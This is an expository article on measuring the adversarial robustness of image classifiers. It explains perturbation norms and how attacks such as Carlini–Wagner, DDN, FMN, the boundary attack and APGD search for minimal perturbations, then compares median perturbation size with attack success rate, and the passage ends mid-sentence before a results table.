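# Measuring adversarial robustness by median perturbation size and attack success rate, and comparing attacks across papers

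## Adversarial examples, perturbation size and the two kinds of attack

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to a model's input that makes the model err. Researchers use attacks to estimate a model's robustness, which is how large a change it can withstand, and they compare attacks because a better attack gives a better estimate. Most published results give the median size of the smallest change the attack found for each input, or the share of inputs on which the attack succeeded when no change could exceed a set size. Researchers developed these methods mainly for image classifiers, and images remain the standard example.

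A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. A digital image is represented as a list x of d numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three per pixel if the image is in colour. A neural network computes a score for each class from x and predicts the class with the highest score, C(x). If the correct class is y, an adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ that is close to x but for which C(x′) ≠ y. The difference δ is the perturbation. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples in image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner also made Inception v3, a network for the 1,000-class ImageNet photograph collection, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

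The definition assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class of the image as it was, so a new prediction is an error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption and explains why random testing is a poor substitute for an attack, which deliberately searches for failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the system will almost certainly look flawless.

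### Why researchers attack instead of computing the answer

For each input x, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction has a definite size, d*(x). Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that finding this perturbation is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers. This means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

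Exact solvers do exist for networks built from ReLU units, the usual building block. A ReLU unit passes a positive number on unchanged (on) and replaces a negative one with zero (off). Once the state of every unit is known, the whole network is a linear function and the problem becomes easy, but n undecided units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) used an optimisation solver to search these combinations, after first proving for as many units as possible that no allowed perturbation could switch them. It tested one classifier on MNIST, a standard set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with no pixel allowed to change by more than a tenth of the brightness range. It found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none.

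Verifiers have improved since then, but they still don't scale to the networks people actually use, so an attack is usually the only option for those. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, put the limit of such exact formulations at a few thousand ReLU units. Tjeng and colleagues got past 100,000, but only because they could determine the state of a large fraction of them in advance. Newer verifiers handle larger networks by computing bounds on the outputs and, where those bounds are too loose, splitting the problem into cases. Even so, the vision transformers in this year's verification competition have two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The task there is to rule out adversarial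 changes of a single brightness step out of 255, within 100 seconds per image. The competition does include one network with 138 million parameters, though some of its tasks perturb only one pixel.

### Four ways to measure a change

Perturbation size is the distance between the original and the changed input in a stated norm. The general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the sum of the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows, the largest single change dominates, and the limit, ℓ∞, is simply that largest change. The ℓ0 "norm" counts how many entries changed at all. (The formula does not cover p = 0, but the name has stuck.)

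A grey-scale MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. The table compares two changes to such an image. The first brightens one pixel by 0.6 and darkens another by 0.8. The second is a faint change that shifts every pixel by 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Norm | What it measures | Two pixels, by 0.6 and 0.8 | All 784 pixels, by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of changed entries | 2 | 784 |
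| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 1.4 | 24.6 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean distance | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.8 | 0.031 |

The two-pixel change is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so which change is smaller depends on the norm.

The scale matters just as much. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, while many attack papers rescale it to run from 0 to 1. On the file's scale, the same two pixels move by 153 and 204 steps, so the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes become 357, 255 and 204, while the ℓ0 count stays at 2. A budget written as "8/255" is on the 0-to-1 scale and equals eight of the file's steps. In the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel may move by up to that amount in either direction at the same time.

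Definitions also vary in smaller ways. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once in ℓ0 if any of its three values differs. The formula in the documentation of *Foolbox* (2017), a software library of attacks, counts each value separately, so a pixel with all three values changed counts as 1 under the first definition and 3 under the second. The library also divided by the full brightness range before measuring, which removes the scale problem, but one of its distances was the mean squared change, with no square root. That distance is 0.0013 for the two-pixel example, while ℓ2 is 1.0.

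None of these norms matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting a highly limited picture of real threats. They defend it as well defined, and argue that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly also fail under more realistic ones.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients to find how to change each pixel to push the prediction towards an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model, which means sending it an input and seeing the output. The output may contain the probabilities of all classes or only the top label, and the number of queries may be limited.

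Robustness evaluations mostly assume white-box access. One reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. Another is that a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the converse does not hold.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong class t, C(x′) = t. Since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one. Targeted results also depend on how the target is chosen, and Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Running a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeping the smallest successful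 perturbation gives an untargeted attack, which sometimes does better than a single untargeted run.

### Two problems

An attacker wants an error and wants a small perturbation, and the two aims pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort attacks into two families according to which aim becomes the constraint. A minimum-norm attack insists on the error and shrinks the perturbation:

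minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The last condition keeps every brightness value within its legal range. A fixed-budget attack takes the largest permitted size ε, the perturbation budget, as given, and pushes towards an error inside it:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here f(x + δ) is the network's output and L is a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct class. The loss only guides the search. The attack succeeds if the predicted class is wrong, and an input with a high loss may still be classified correctly.

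For each input, a minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation size, while a fixed-budget attack returns success or failure. An adversarial example exists within the budget ε exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε, so a fixed-budget method can also find the size through a binary search over ε. Tjeng and colleagues suggest using this search to turn a solver for bounded perturbations into one for minimum distances.

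### The robustness curve

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that an attack found for input x. Set it to 0 if the model misclassifies x before any attack, and to infinity if the attack found nothing. The robust accuracy at budget ε is

ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of test inputs)

Plotting this against ε gives the robustness curve. The curve starts at the model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and never rises as ε grows. It must eventually fall, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with one of another class. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

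Suppose an attack on model A finds perturbations of size 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255, for nine of ten images and fails on the tenth. Six of these sizes are within a budget of 8/255, so the attack success rate at that budget is 60% and the robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the success rate, is 40%. The median perturbation size is the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images, here 5/255. Both measures can be read from the curve of success rate against budget.

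Suppose model B gives 0, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8. Its median is also 5/255, but the attack breaks all ten images at 8/255. The order is reversed at 3/255, where the attack breaks four images for model A and only one for model B. The two curves cross, which neither the median nor the success rate at one budget can show. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommended plotting the whole curve for this reason. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still lists among the obstacles to comparing attacks that some papers report success rates and others report medians.

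The number of runs needed to plot success rate against perturbation size depends on the attack. A minimum-norm attack needs only one run per image, because the evaluator can then count how many of the resulting perturbations fall within each size threshold. A fixed-budget attack gives one point on the curve per run, so the evaluator must repeat it for each budget or search separately for the smallest budget at which it succeeds on each image.

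### Every attack result is an upper bound

Any adversarial example that an attack finds is real, but a closer one may exist. The measured distance d(x) is therefore at least the true minimum d*(x), and the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every budget. Any error makes robust accuracy and median size too high and the success rate too low, so a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that a stronger attack causes more misclassifications and so brings the bound closer to the true value.

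Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden networks, is the classic example of a defence that looked strong because the attacks were weak. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on 100% of images against the same networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about current benchmarks, where a high robust accuracy may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack.

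We can check how loose the bound is only where an exact answer is available. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran 90 targeted searches under ℓ∞ on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, using ten images with nine wrong classes each. The exact solver finished on 38 of them. On those, the average size was 0.042 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.038 for the true minimum, an average improvement of about 12%. The attack was fairly close on average, but in many individual cases across their experiments the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller, because following the gradient had led the attack to a nearby solution that was not the nearest. It is unknown whether the gap is similar on a network a thousand times larger, where no exact answer is available for comparison.

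Anyone can check a claimed adversarial example by measuring its distance from the original input and running the model on it once. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten this check for the 2026 competition because rounding can flip the label of an input almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. A failed search does not show that no adversarial example exists within the budget. That requires a proof, which gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas a successful attack gives an upper bound.

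This one-sidedness makes it easier to compare attacks. If two attacks run on the same model and inputs, the one with the lower curve gives the better estimate, even when the true curve is unknown. Comparing models is riskier, since one model's curve may lie above another's only because the attack worked badly on it.

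## Finding the smallest perturbation for one input

The median and the success rate are both computed from d(x), the size of the smallest perturbation found for each input x. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the true minimum. Neural networks have no such formula, but most attacks on them use the linear one at some step.

### A linear classifier

In a two-pixel example, the image is x = (0.6, 0.8) and a classifier computes the score s(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, 4) and b = −4. It predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Here the score is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 − 4 = 1, so the prediction is A. The decision boundary, where the score is 0, is a straight line. A change δ alters the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the attacker has to lower the score by 1 to reach the boundary. The smallest δ that does this depends on the norm used to measure it.

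| Norm | Cheapest way to lower the score by 1 | δ | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | move both pixels in proportion to their weights | (−0.12, −0.16) | 1/5 |
| ℓ∞ | move both pixels by the same amount | (−1/7, −1/7) | 1/7 |
| ℓ1 | put the whole change on the pixel with the larger weight | (0, −1/4) | 1/4 |

The divisors 5, 7 and 4 are three norms of w: its Euclidean length, the sum of its entries and its largest entry. In general the smallest change in the ℓp norm is

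|s(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, which limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change the score. A perturbation of the size given by the formula only reaches the boundary, so the attacker needs a slightly larger one to cross it. The formula also doesn't account for the requirement that pixel brightness stay between 0 and 1. All three changes in the table meet this requirement, but if a pixel had to leave that range, the true minimum would be larger.

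### Why a network needs a search

For a neural network, the closest equivalent of w is the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each pixel. Unlike w, the gradient differs from point to point, so putting it into the linear formula gives a reliable estimate of the distance to the boundary only when the boundary is close.

Attacks guide the search with a smoother quantity than the predicted label, which stays constant until the image crosses the boundary and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A common choice is the margin m(x), the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive while the prediction is right and negative once it is wrong.

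DeepFool, an early minimum-norm attack, simply applies the linear formula again and again. With two classes and a score f, each step is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

On the linear example, one step lands on the boundary at (0.48, 0.64). On modern image classifiers, DeepFool typically finds an adversarial example in fewer than four steps, but often not the nearest one. At a true ℓ2 minimum, the perturbed image lies exactly on the boundary and the perturbation is at a right angle to it. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) checked DeepFool's output for both properties on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. DeepFool's perturbations could typically be shrunk by about a tenth before the images stopped fooling the network, because DeepFool halts at the first misclassified point, which may lie well beyond the boundary.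 Many perturbations also weren't at a right angle to the boundary, because each step heads for the boundary from the current point rather than from the original image.

To correct this, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues run DeepFool until the label flips, keep only the part of the perturbation that lies along the gradient at that point, and repeat. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, this reduced the median ℓ2 size from 0.15 to 0.10 but took 32 gradient computations per image instead of 14.

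Anyone can run the same two checks on the output of an ℓ2 attack. If no pixel has hit its brightness limit, a perturbation that fails either check is not minimal. Passing both suggests that the perturbation is minimal but doesn't prove it, because the boundary may be closer to the image somewhere else.

### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty with a searched constant

Carlini and Wagner replaced the constrained problem with a single sum that gradient descent can minimise. In its untargeted form it is

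minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is a penalty that disappears once the prediction is wrong, and the constant c sets its weight. (The original attack is targeted, so its penalty compares the target class with the best of the others.)

The linear example shows how c affects the minimum. Let the margin be the score, and let δ have length t and point straight at the boundary. The sum is then t² + c(1 − 5t) until t reaches 0.2. With c = 0.04, the minimum is at t = 0.1, halfway to the boundary, so the attack fails. With c = 0.08, the minimum is at t = 0.2, the correct distance to the boundary, and it stays there for every larger c.

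When attacking a network, too large a constant c makes the penalty dominate the first steps of gradient descent. Those steps move towards whichever error is easiest to reach, and the search ends with a larger perturbation than necessary. The attack therefore looks for the smallest c that produces an adversarial input. It runs the whole minimisation with one value of c, lowers c if the result is adversarial, raises it if not, and repeats. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or up to 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. The smallest working constant gave a perturbation within 5% of the one from the best constant in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

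The result must be a valid image, so the attack keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 by optimising a new variable v, where x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1). At the end, it rounds each pixel to a whole brightness step. Rounding can undo an attack that relies on very small changes. If it does, a further search adjusts one pixel at a time.

The range of constants searched and the number of search steps matter most. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best constant for an MNIST image can be anywhere from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Networks defended by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, often need larger constants than ordinary networks do. If the range is too narrow or there are too few steps, the search leaves many images with a poor constant.

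Rony and colleagues also cut the attack to 100 steps in total, after tuning its settings for that length. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the median ℓ2 size was 0.40 for the long version. It rose to 0.96 when all 100 steps used one constant and to 1.34 when the steps were split evenly among four constants. All three versions fooled the network on every image, so readers couldn't tell from the success rate without a size limit that the two short versions had stopped far too early.

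The choice of loss also matters. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is almost flat around an image that the network classifies confidently. It becomes very steep on the way to the boundary, so a constant large enough to start the search is far too large later on. Carlini and Wagner tried seven loss functions and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The margin between the raw class scores did best, and several later attacks adopted it.

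Even with good settings, gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Random restarts reduce this risk. The attack starts again from several random points around the original image, each no further from it than the closest adversarial example found so far, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

The ℓ∞ version needs a different distance term because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, gradient descent shrinks the first and lets the second grow, then does the reverse, and makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a ceiling τ. The ceiling starts at 1 and drops by 10% each time the attack gets all changes below it, so reaching 8/255 takes 33 rounds. The search ends at the first round that fails, even if a longer run at that ceiling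 would have succeeded. Their ℓ0 version repeatedly runs the ℓ2 attack and freezes the pixel whose change contributed least to the error, stopping when changes to the remaining pixels can no longer fool the model.

### DDN and FMN: a radius that grows and shrinks

Rony and colleagues did away with the constant altogether. Their attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), stores the direction of the perturbation and its length, the radius ε, and updates them separately. Each step goes as follows:

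1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and rescale it to length 1, so that flat and steep regions produce equally long steps.
2. Move the perturbation a distance α along that gradient.
3. Multiply ε by 0.95 if the current image is adversarial and by 1.05 if it is not.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε, then clip and round the pixels to legal values.

The radius starts at 1, and α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

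On the linear example the gradient always points in the right direction, so DDN only has to find the radius. Ignoring rounding, the radius first rises to 1.05, because the original image is not adversarial. Thirty-two cuts of 5% reduce it to 0.2034, and one more takes it to 0.193, just short of the boundary. It then moves back and forth across the boundary. Each pair of moves multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the successful radii shrink slowly, to 0.2029, then 0.2024, and so on. After 45 steps the best is 0.2004, within 0.2% of the true minimum. About half of these later images are not adversarial, so the attack must return the smallest adversarial example from the whole run rather than the last image.

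The update factor and the number of steps K limit how far the radius can move. It can't fall below ε₀(1 − γ)ᴷ, where ε₀ is the starting radius and γ is the fraction by which each step can cut it. With ε₀ = 1, γ = 0.05 and 100 steps, this limit is about 0.006, or 1.5 brightness steps. Rony and colleagues chose γ so that the search could get down to a change of one brightness step in one pixel. With 20 steps the limit would be 0.36, which is more than the median of 0.32 that DDN found on ImageNet with 100 steps, so a 20-step run would overstate the distance for over half of those images. The radius also has an upper limit. If the pixels run from 0 to 255 and the radius still starts at 1, it can reach only about 131 in 100 steps, or roughly 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. A robust image may need a larger perturbation than that, and the attack would then fail only because of this limit.

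DDN works only for ℓ2. Rescaling every perturbation to exactly ε makes it harder to find a good direction in other norms, particularly sparse ones. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) therefore makes the radius an upper limit. Its attack, FMN, takes a step that lowers the margin, then projects the perturbation back to size ε if it has become larger. The projection scales the perturbation down under ℓ2, clips each pixel's change at ε under ℓ∞, and keeps only the ε largest changes under ℓ0.

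FMN updates the radius in one of three ways:

- If the attack has not found an adversarial example yet, ε becomes the current perturbation size plus m / ‖∇m‖_q. This is the linear formula with the gradient in place of w, and on the linear example it gives 1/5, 1/7 or 1/4 at the first step.
- If it has found one before but the current image is not adversarial, ε grows by a factor 1 + γ.
- If the current image is adversarial, ε shrinks by a factor 1 − γ, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

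FMN thus needs no starting radius. Its γ also falls during the run, from γ₀ at the start to γ_K at the end:

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Pintor and colleagues started from 0.05 or 0.3 and ended at 0.0001, so the swings across the boundary die out.

The step size α is the setting that needs the most care, especially under ℓ∞. FMN rescales the gradient to an ℓ2 length of 1, and a step of that length spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image changes each pixel by only 1/28. Pintor and colleagues tried initial step sizes of 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞, compared with 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms. An ℓ∞ run with a step size chosen for ℓ2 may not move far enough.

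FMN can also stall on robust networks, because their output may be flat or noisy around the original image, so the first gradients don't give a useful direction. On an MNIST network trained to be verifiably robust, FMN's median ℓ2 perturbation size was 0.94 when Pintor and colleagues picked the best of several settings for each image, and 1.56 when they used one setting for all images. DDN's medians on the same network were 0.79 and 1.15, so at least some of FMN's perturbations were larger than necessary, even with the best settings. FMN can start from an image of another class instead of the original image, which lets it begin near the boundary.

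### Brendel–Bethge: a walk along the boundary

The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) always starts from an image, often very different from the original, that the model already assigns to another class. It then moves along the decision boundary towards the original.

In their experiments the starting point was the closest such image in the dataset. A binary search of up to ten steps along the straight line between the two images then finds a point on the boundary. From there, each move s from the current point z solves a small optimisation problem:

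minimise ‖z + s − x‖ₚ subject to m(z) + ∇m(z)·s = 0, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and z + s ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The move should bring the image as close as possible to the original x. The first condition puts the new point on the boundary, as predicted from the local gradient. The second limits the length of the move, because the prediction holds only near the current point. The area within this limit is called the trust region.

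Suppose the walk on the linear example starts from the image (1, 0), which has a score of −1 and so belongs to class B. The line from there to x = (0.6, 0.8) crosses the boundary at (0.8, 0.4), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.447 from x. If each move is at most 0.1 long, the next four points on the boundary are at distances 0.361, 0.283, 0.224 and 0.2, which is the true minimum. Every prediction is exact here because the boundary is straight. On a network, each move lands slightly off the boundary, and the next move has to correct the error.

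The argument for this detour is that gradients are more reliable near the boundary. Some defences, deliberately or not, flatten the network's output around ordinary images, so an attack that starts there has no useful gradient to follow. Results on an adversarially trained MNIST network fit this explanation. The boundary walk found perturbations with a median ℓ2 size of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though Brendel and colleagues had tuned both attacks.

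The size of the trust region had little effect. Changing it a hundredfold in either direction made the results less than 15% worse, while a tenfold change in the Carlini–Wagner attack's learning rate made that attack's results almost 50% worse. The starting point matters more. With one setting and one repetition instead of eight settings and five repetitions, results were 15% to 19% worse. The network's boundary winds around the image, so a walk along it can end at a point that is closer to the image than its neighbors are but isn't the closest overall. The attack can't begin without an adversarial starting image. Croce and Hein's boundary attack also uses local linear estimates to stay close to the boundary but doesn't need such an image.

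### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

A fixed-budget attack solves an easier problem, because keeping a perturbation within a known limit is simple. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the image a short way in the direction that increases the loss and then projects the perturbation back inside the budget. Under ℓ∞ it usually moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and clips each pixel's total change at ±ε.

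How well PGD works depends on its step size. If the steps are too long, the image jumps around inside the budget, and if they are too short, the attack runs out of steps before the image has moved far enough. Croce and Hein's APGD (auto-PGD) adjusts the step size automatically. At fixed points in the run, it checks whether progress has stalled, and if so, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It also adds momentum, so each move keeps part of the previous one.

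To get a distance from such an attack, the evaluator runs it at several budgets. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until there has been one of each. The distance must then lie between those two budgets, and the remaining runs bisect that interval. AttackBench uses ten runs in all, starting from a budget of 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞.

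Here is the search run on an image for which the attack succeeds at any ℓ∞ budget of at least 5.3/255. Budgets are in units of 1/255.

| Run | Budget | Outcome | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails | above 1 |
| 2 | 2 | fails | above 2 |
| 3 | 4 | fails | above 4 |
| 4 | 8 | succeeds | 4 to 8 |
| 5 | 6 | succeeds | 4 to 6 |
| 6 | 5 | fails | 5 to 6 |
| 7 | 5.5 | succeeds | 5 to 5.5 |
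| 8 | 5.25 | fails | 5.25 to 5.5 |
| 9 | 5.375 | succeeds | 5.25 to 5.375 |
| 10 | 5.3125 | succeeds | 5.25 to 5.3125 |

The search returns 5.3125/255, which is very close. The search is less precise for robust images, because doubling uses more of the ten runs. If the attack needs 41/255, the first success comes at 64/255 in the seventh run. The last three runs test 48/255, 40/255 and 44/255, and the search returns 44/255, which is about 7% too large.

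A missed success does more damage, because under the rule a failure means that no adversarial example exists within that budget, when the attack may just have overlooked one. If the fifth run above had failed by bad luck at 6/255, the search would never have gone below that budget again and would have ended at about 6.06/255, 14% above the right answer.

Such misses become more likely when each run is short. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 model passes per image for the whole search. This leaves about 200 for each of the ten runs, enough for 100 steps of one forward and one backward pass each. Restarts also use up these passes. One library's version of APGD restarted five times at every budget and ran out of passes before it had tried the smaller budgets. The restarts therefore made the reported distances larger, although more restarts normally make an attack stronger.

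### APGDmin: the radius search inside one run

The repeated search wastes computation because most runs use budgets far from the smallest one that works, and each run starts from scratch. Scionis and colleagues avoid this with APGDmin, a version of APGD that changes each image's radius separately at every step.

The attack sets and updates the radius as FMN does. It computes the first radius with the linear formula, dividing by the dual norm of the gradient. After a success, the radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure it expands. These changes get smaller along a cosine curve. The attack moves as APGD does, with two adjustments. When the radius changes from εₜ to εₜ₊₁, the attack scales the step size by the same ratio εₜ₊₁/εₜ, which keeps the step the same fraction of the radius. When a checkpoint halves the step size, the attack resumes from the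 best adversarial example found so far.

For ℓ1, APGDmin, like the ℓ1 version of APGD, changes only some of the pixels in each step, uses no momentum, and projects onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the ℓ1 limit and the brightness limits. Applying the two limits one after the other gives a different result, because clipping a pixel at black or white leaves part of the ℓ1 allowance unused.

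The evaluator still has to choose APGDmin's loss, run length and number of restarts. Scionis and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, or 1,000 model passes, with two losses and up to five random restarts. When a selection procedure divided 12,000 passes among several ℓ1 attacks, it assigned three quarters of them to APGDmin. APGDmin's restarts alone took 7,000 passes, so a single run evidently misses closer adversarial examples on some images. Like the other gradient attacks, APGDmin may fail on a defence that hides or distorts its gradients.

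Like any minimum-norm attack, APGDmin gives the whole robustness curve from one run per image. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, tests one perturbation budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets per model and join the points with straight lines to draw its curve.

A fixed-budget attack can use all its passes on the one threshold the evaluator cares about. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack with their own combination of minimum-norm attacks under ℓ∞, on 13 models not used to choose the combination. Over the whole robust-accuracy curve, the minimum-norm attacks did at least as well as AutoAttack on ten of the models. At AutoAttack's standard budget, they did at least as well on only five, though the average difference in robust accuracy was just 0.2 percentage points.

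## Summarising a test set by its median perturbation size

A minimum-norm attack run on 1,000 images produces 1,000 perturbation sizes, including a zero for each image the model already misclassified and an infinity for each image on which the attack fails. Papers on these attacks usually report the mean of these sizes or, more usefully, the median.

### Two attacks on nine inputs

The table gives invented results for two attacks on the same model. The model classifies all nine inputs correctly before any attack.

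| Input | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 9 | failure | 0.9 |

If the failure counts as infinite, the median is the fifth of the nine values, which is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. A is better by this measure. The mean over successful attacks is 5.1/8, or about 0.64, for A and 5.15/9, or about 0.57, for B, so by the mean B is better. (By success rate, either attack can win, depending on the budget.)

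The two summaries rank the attacks differently because A finds smaller perturbations on the five easiest inputs and B finds smaller ones on the four hardest. The median depends only on the budget needed to break the easier half of the inputs, while the mean depends on every success and is affected most by the largest perturbations.

The same reversal occurs in real data. Rony and colleagues ran DeepFool and a 1,000-step version of DDN on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. DeepFool had the smaller median ℓ2 size, 0.27 against 0.32, but the larger mean over successes, 0.38 against 0.36. It also failed on 1.5% of the photographs. Part of DDN's larger median may come from rounding, since DDN rounds every image to whole brightness steps. Rounding can matter at this scale because an ℓ2 size of 0.32, spread evenly over a photograph of 299 × 299 colour pixels, changes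 each value by only about a sixth of a step.

The usual argument for the median is that a few extreme values can't move it. If A's perturbation on input 8 were 15 instead of 1.5, its mean would rise from 0.64 to 2.3, but its median would still be 0.5. With the median, the evaluator also doesn't have to choose a perturbation size for failures. A mean that includes failures needs a finite value for each one and depends on the value chosen. A's mean over all nine inputs is 0.9 if the failure counts as 3 and 1.7 if it counts as 10, while the median is 0.5 for any value above 0.5.

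For this reason, Rony and colleagues took the mean over successes only but the median over all inputs, setting each failure to the distance between the image and a uniform grey one. For a black-and-white MNIST digit that distance is close to 14, far above any median they reported, so a failure affected the median as an infinite value would have.

### How attacks came to be scored by the median

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) made an early and influential case for the median in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They compared six classifiers of handwritten digits under many attacks. They reported each model's accuracy at a fixed budget, but preferred the median because it is robust to outliers, summarises most of the distributions well and requires no choice of threshold. They assigned a perturbation size of 0 to images that the model already misclassified,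 and an infinite size to failed attacks.

Schott and colleagues' ℓ∞ results show why the threshold worried them. One of the six models was a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Another was Binary ABS, a new classifier that turns every pixel black or white and then checks how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce the image. At a budget of 0.3, Madry's network kept 88% accuracy and Binary ABS kept 77%, but Binary ABS had the larger median perturbation size, 0.44 compared with 0.34. The accuracy of Madry's network fell from 88% to 50% between 0.3 and 0.34, just beyond the budget it was trained for. Schott and colleagues therefore called its lead at 0.3 an artifact of the threshold.

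Summarising a test set by its median perturbation size still involves choosing an accuracy level. The median is the perturbation budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, whereas a success rate is measured at a budget chosen in advance. The 50% level doesn't suit every purpose, and someone who needs a model to be right 95% of the time would care more about the fifth percentile. But 50% is the same for every model, norm and dataset, while a sensible budget has to be chosen separately for each.

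Brendel and colleagues adopted the practice a year later, when they introduced their boundary-walking attack. They considered the median the more natural score for attacks designed to find minimal perturbations, and used it for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ they instead compared accuracies at a fixed budget, because their main competitor there was PGD, a fixed-budget attack. They chose each model's budget so that the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy, which puts the budget near that attack's median perturbation size.

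The comparison covered six models and 1,000 images per evaluation, with both targeted and untargeted attacks. Each attack ran five times per image with every one of its candidate settings, from a single setting for the simplest attack to 96 for Carlini–Wagner. These are the median ℓ2 sizes for untargeted attacks:

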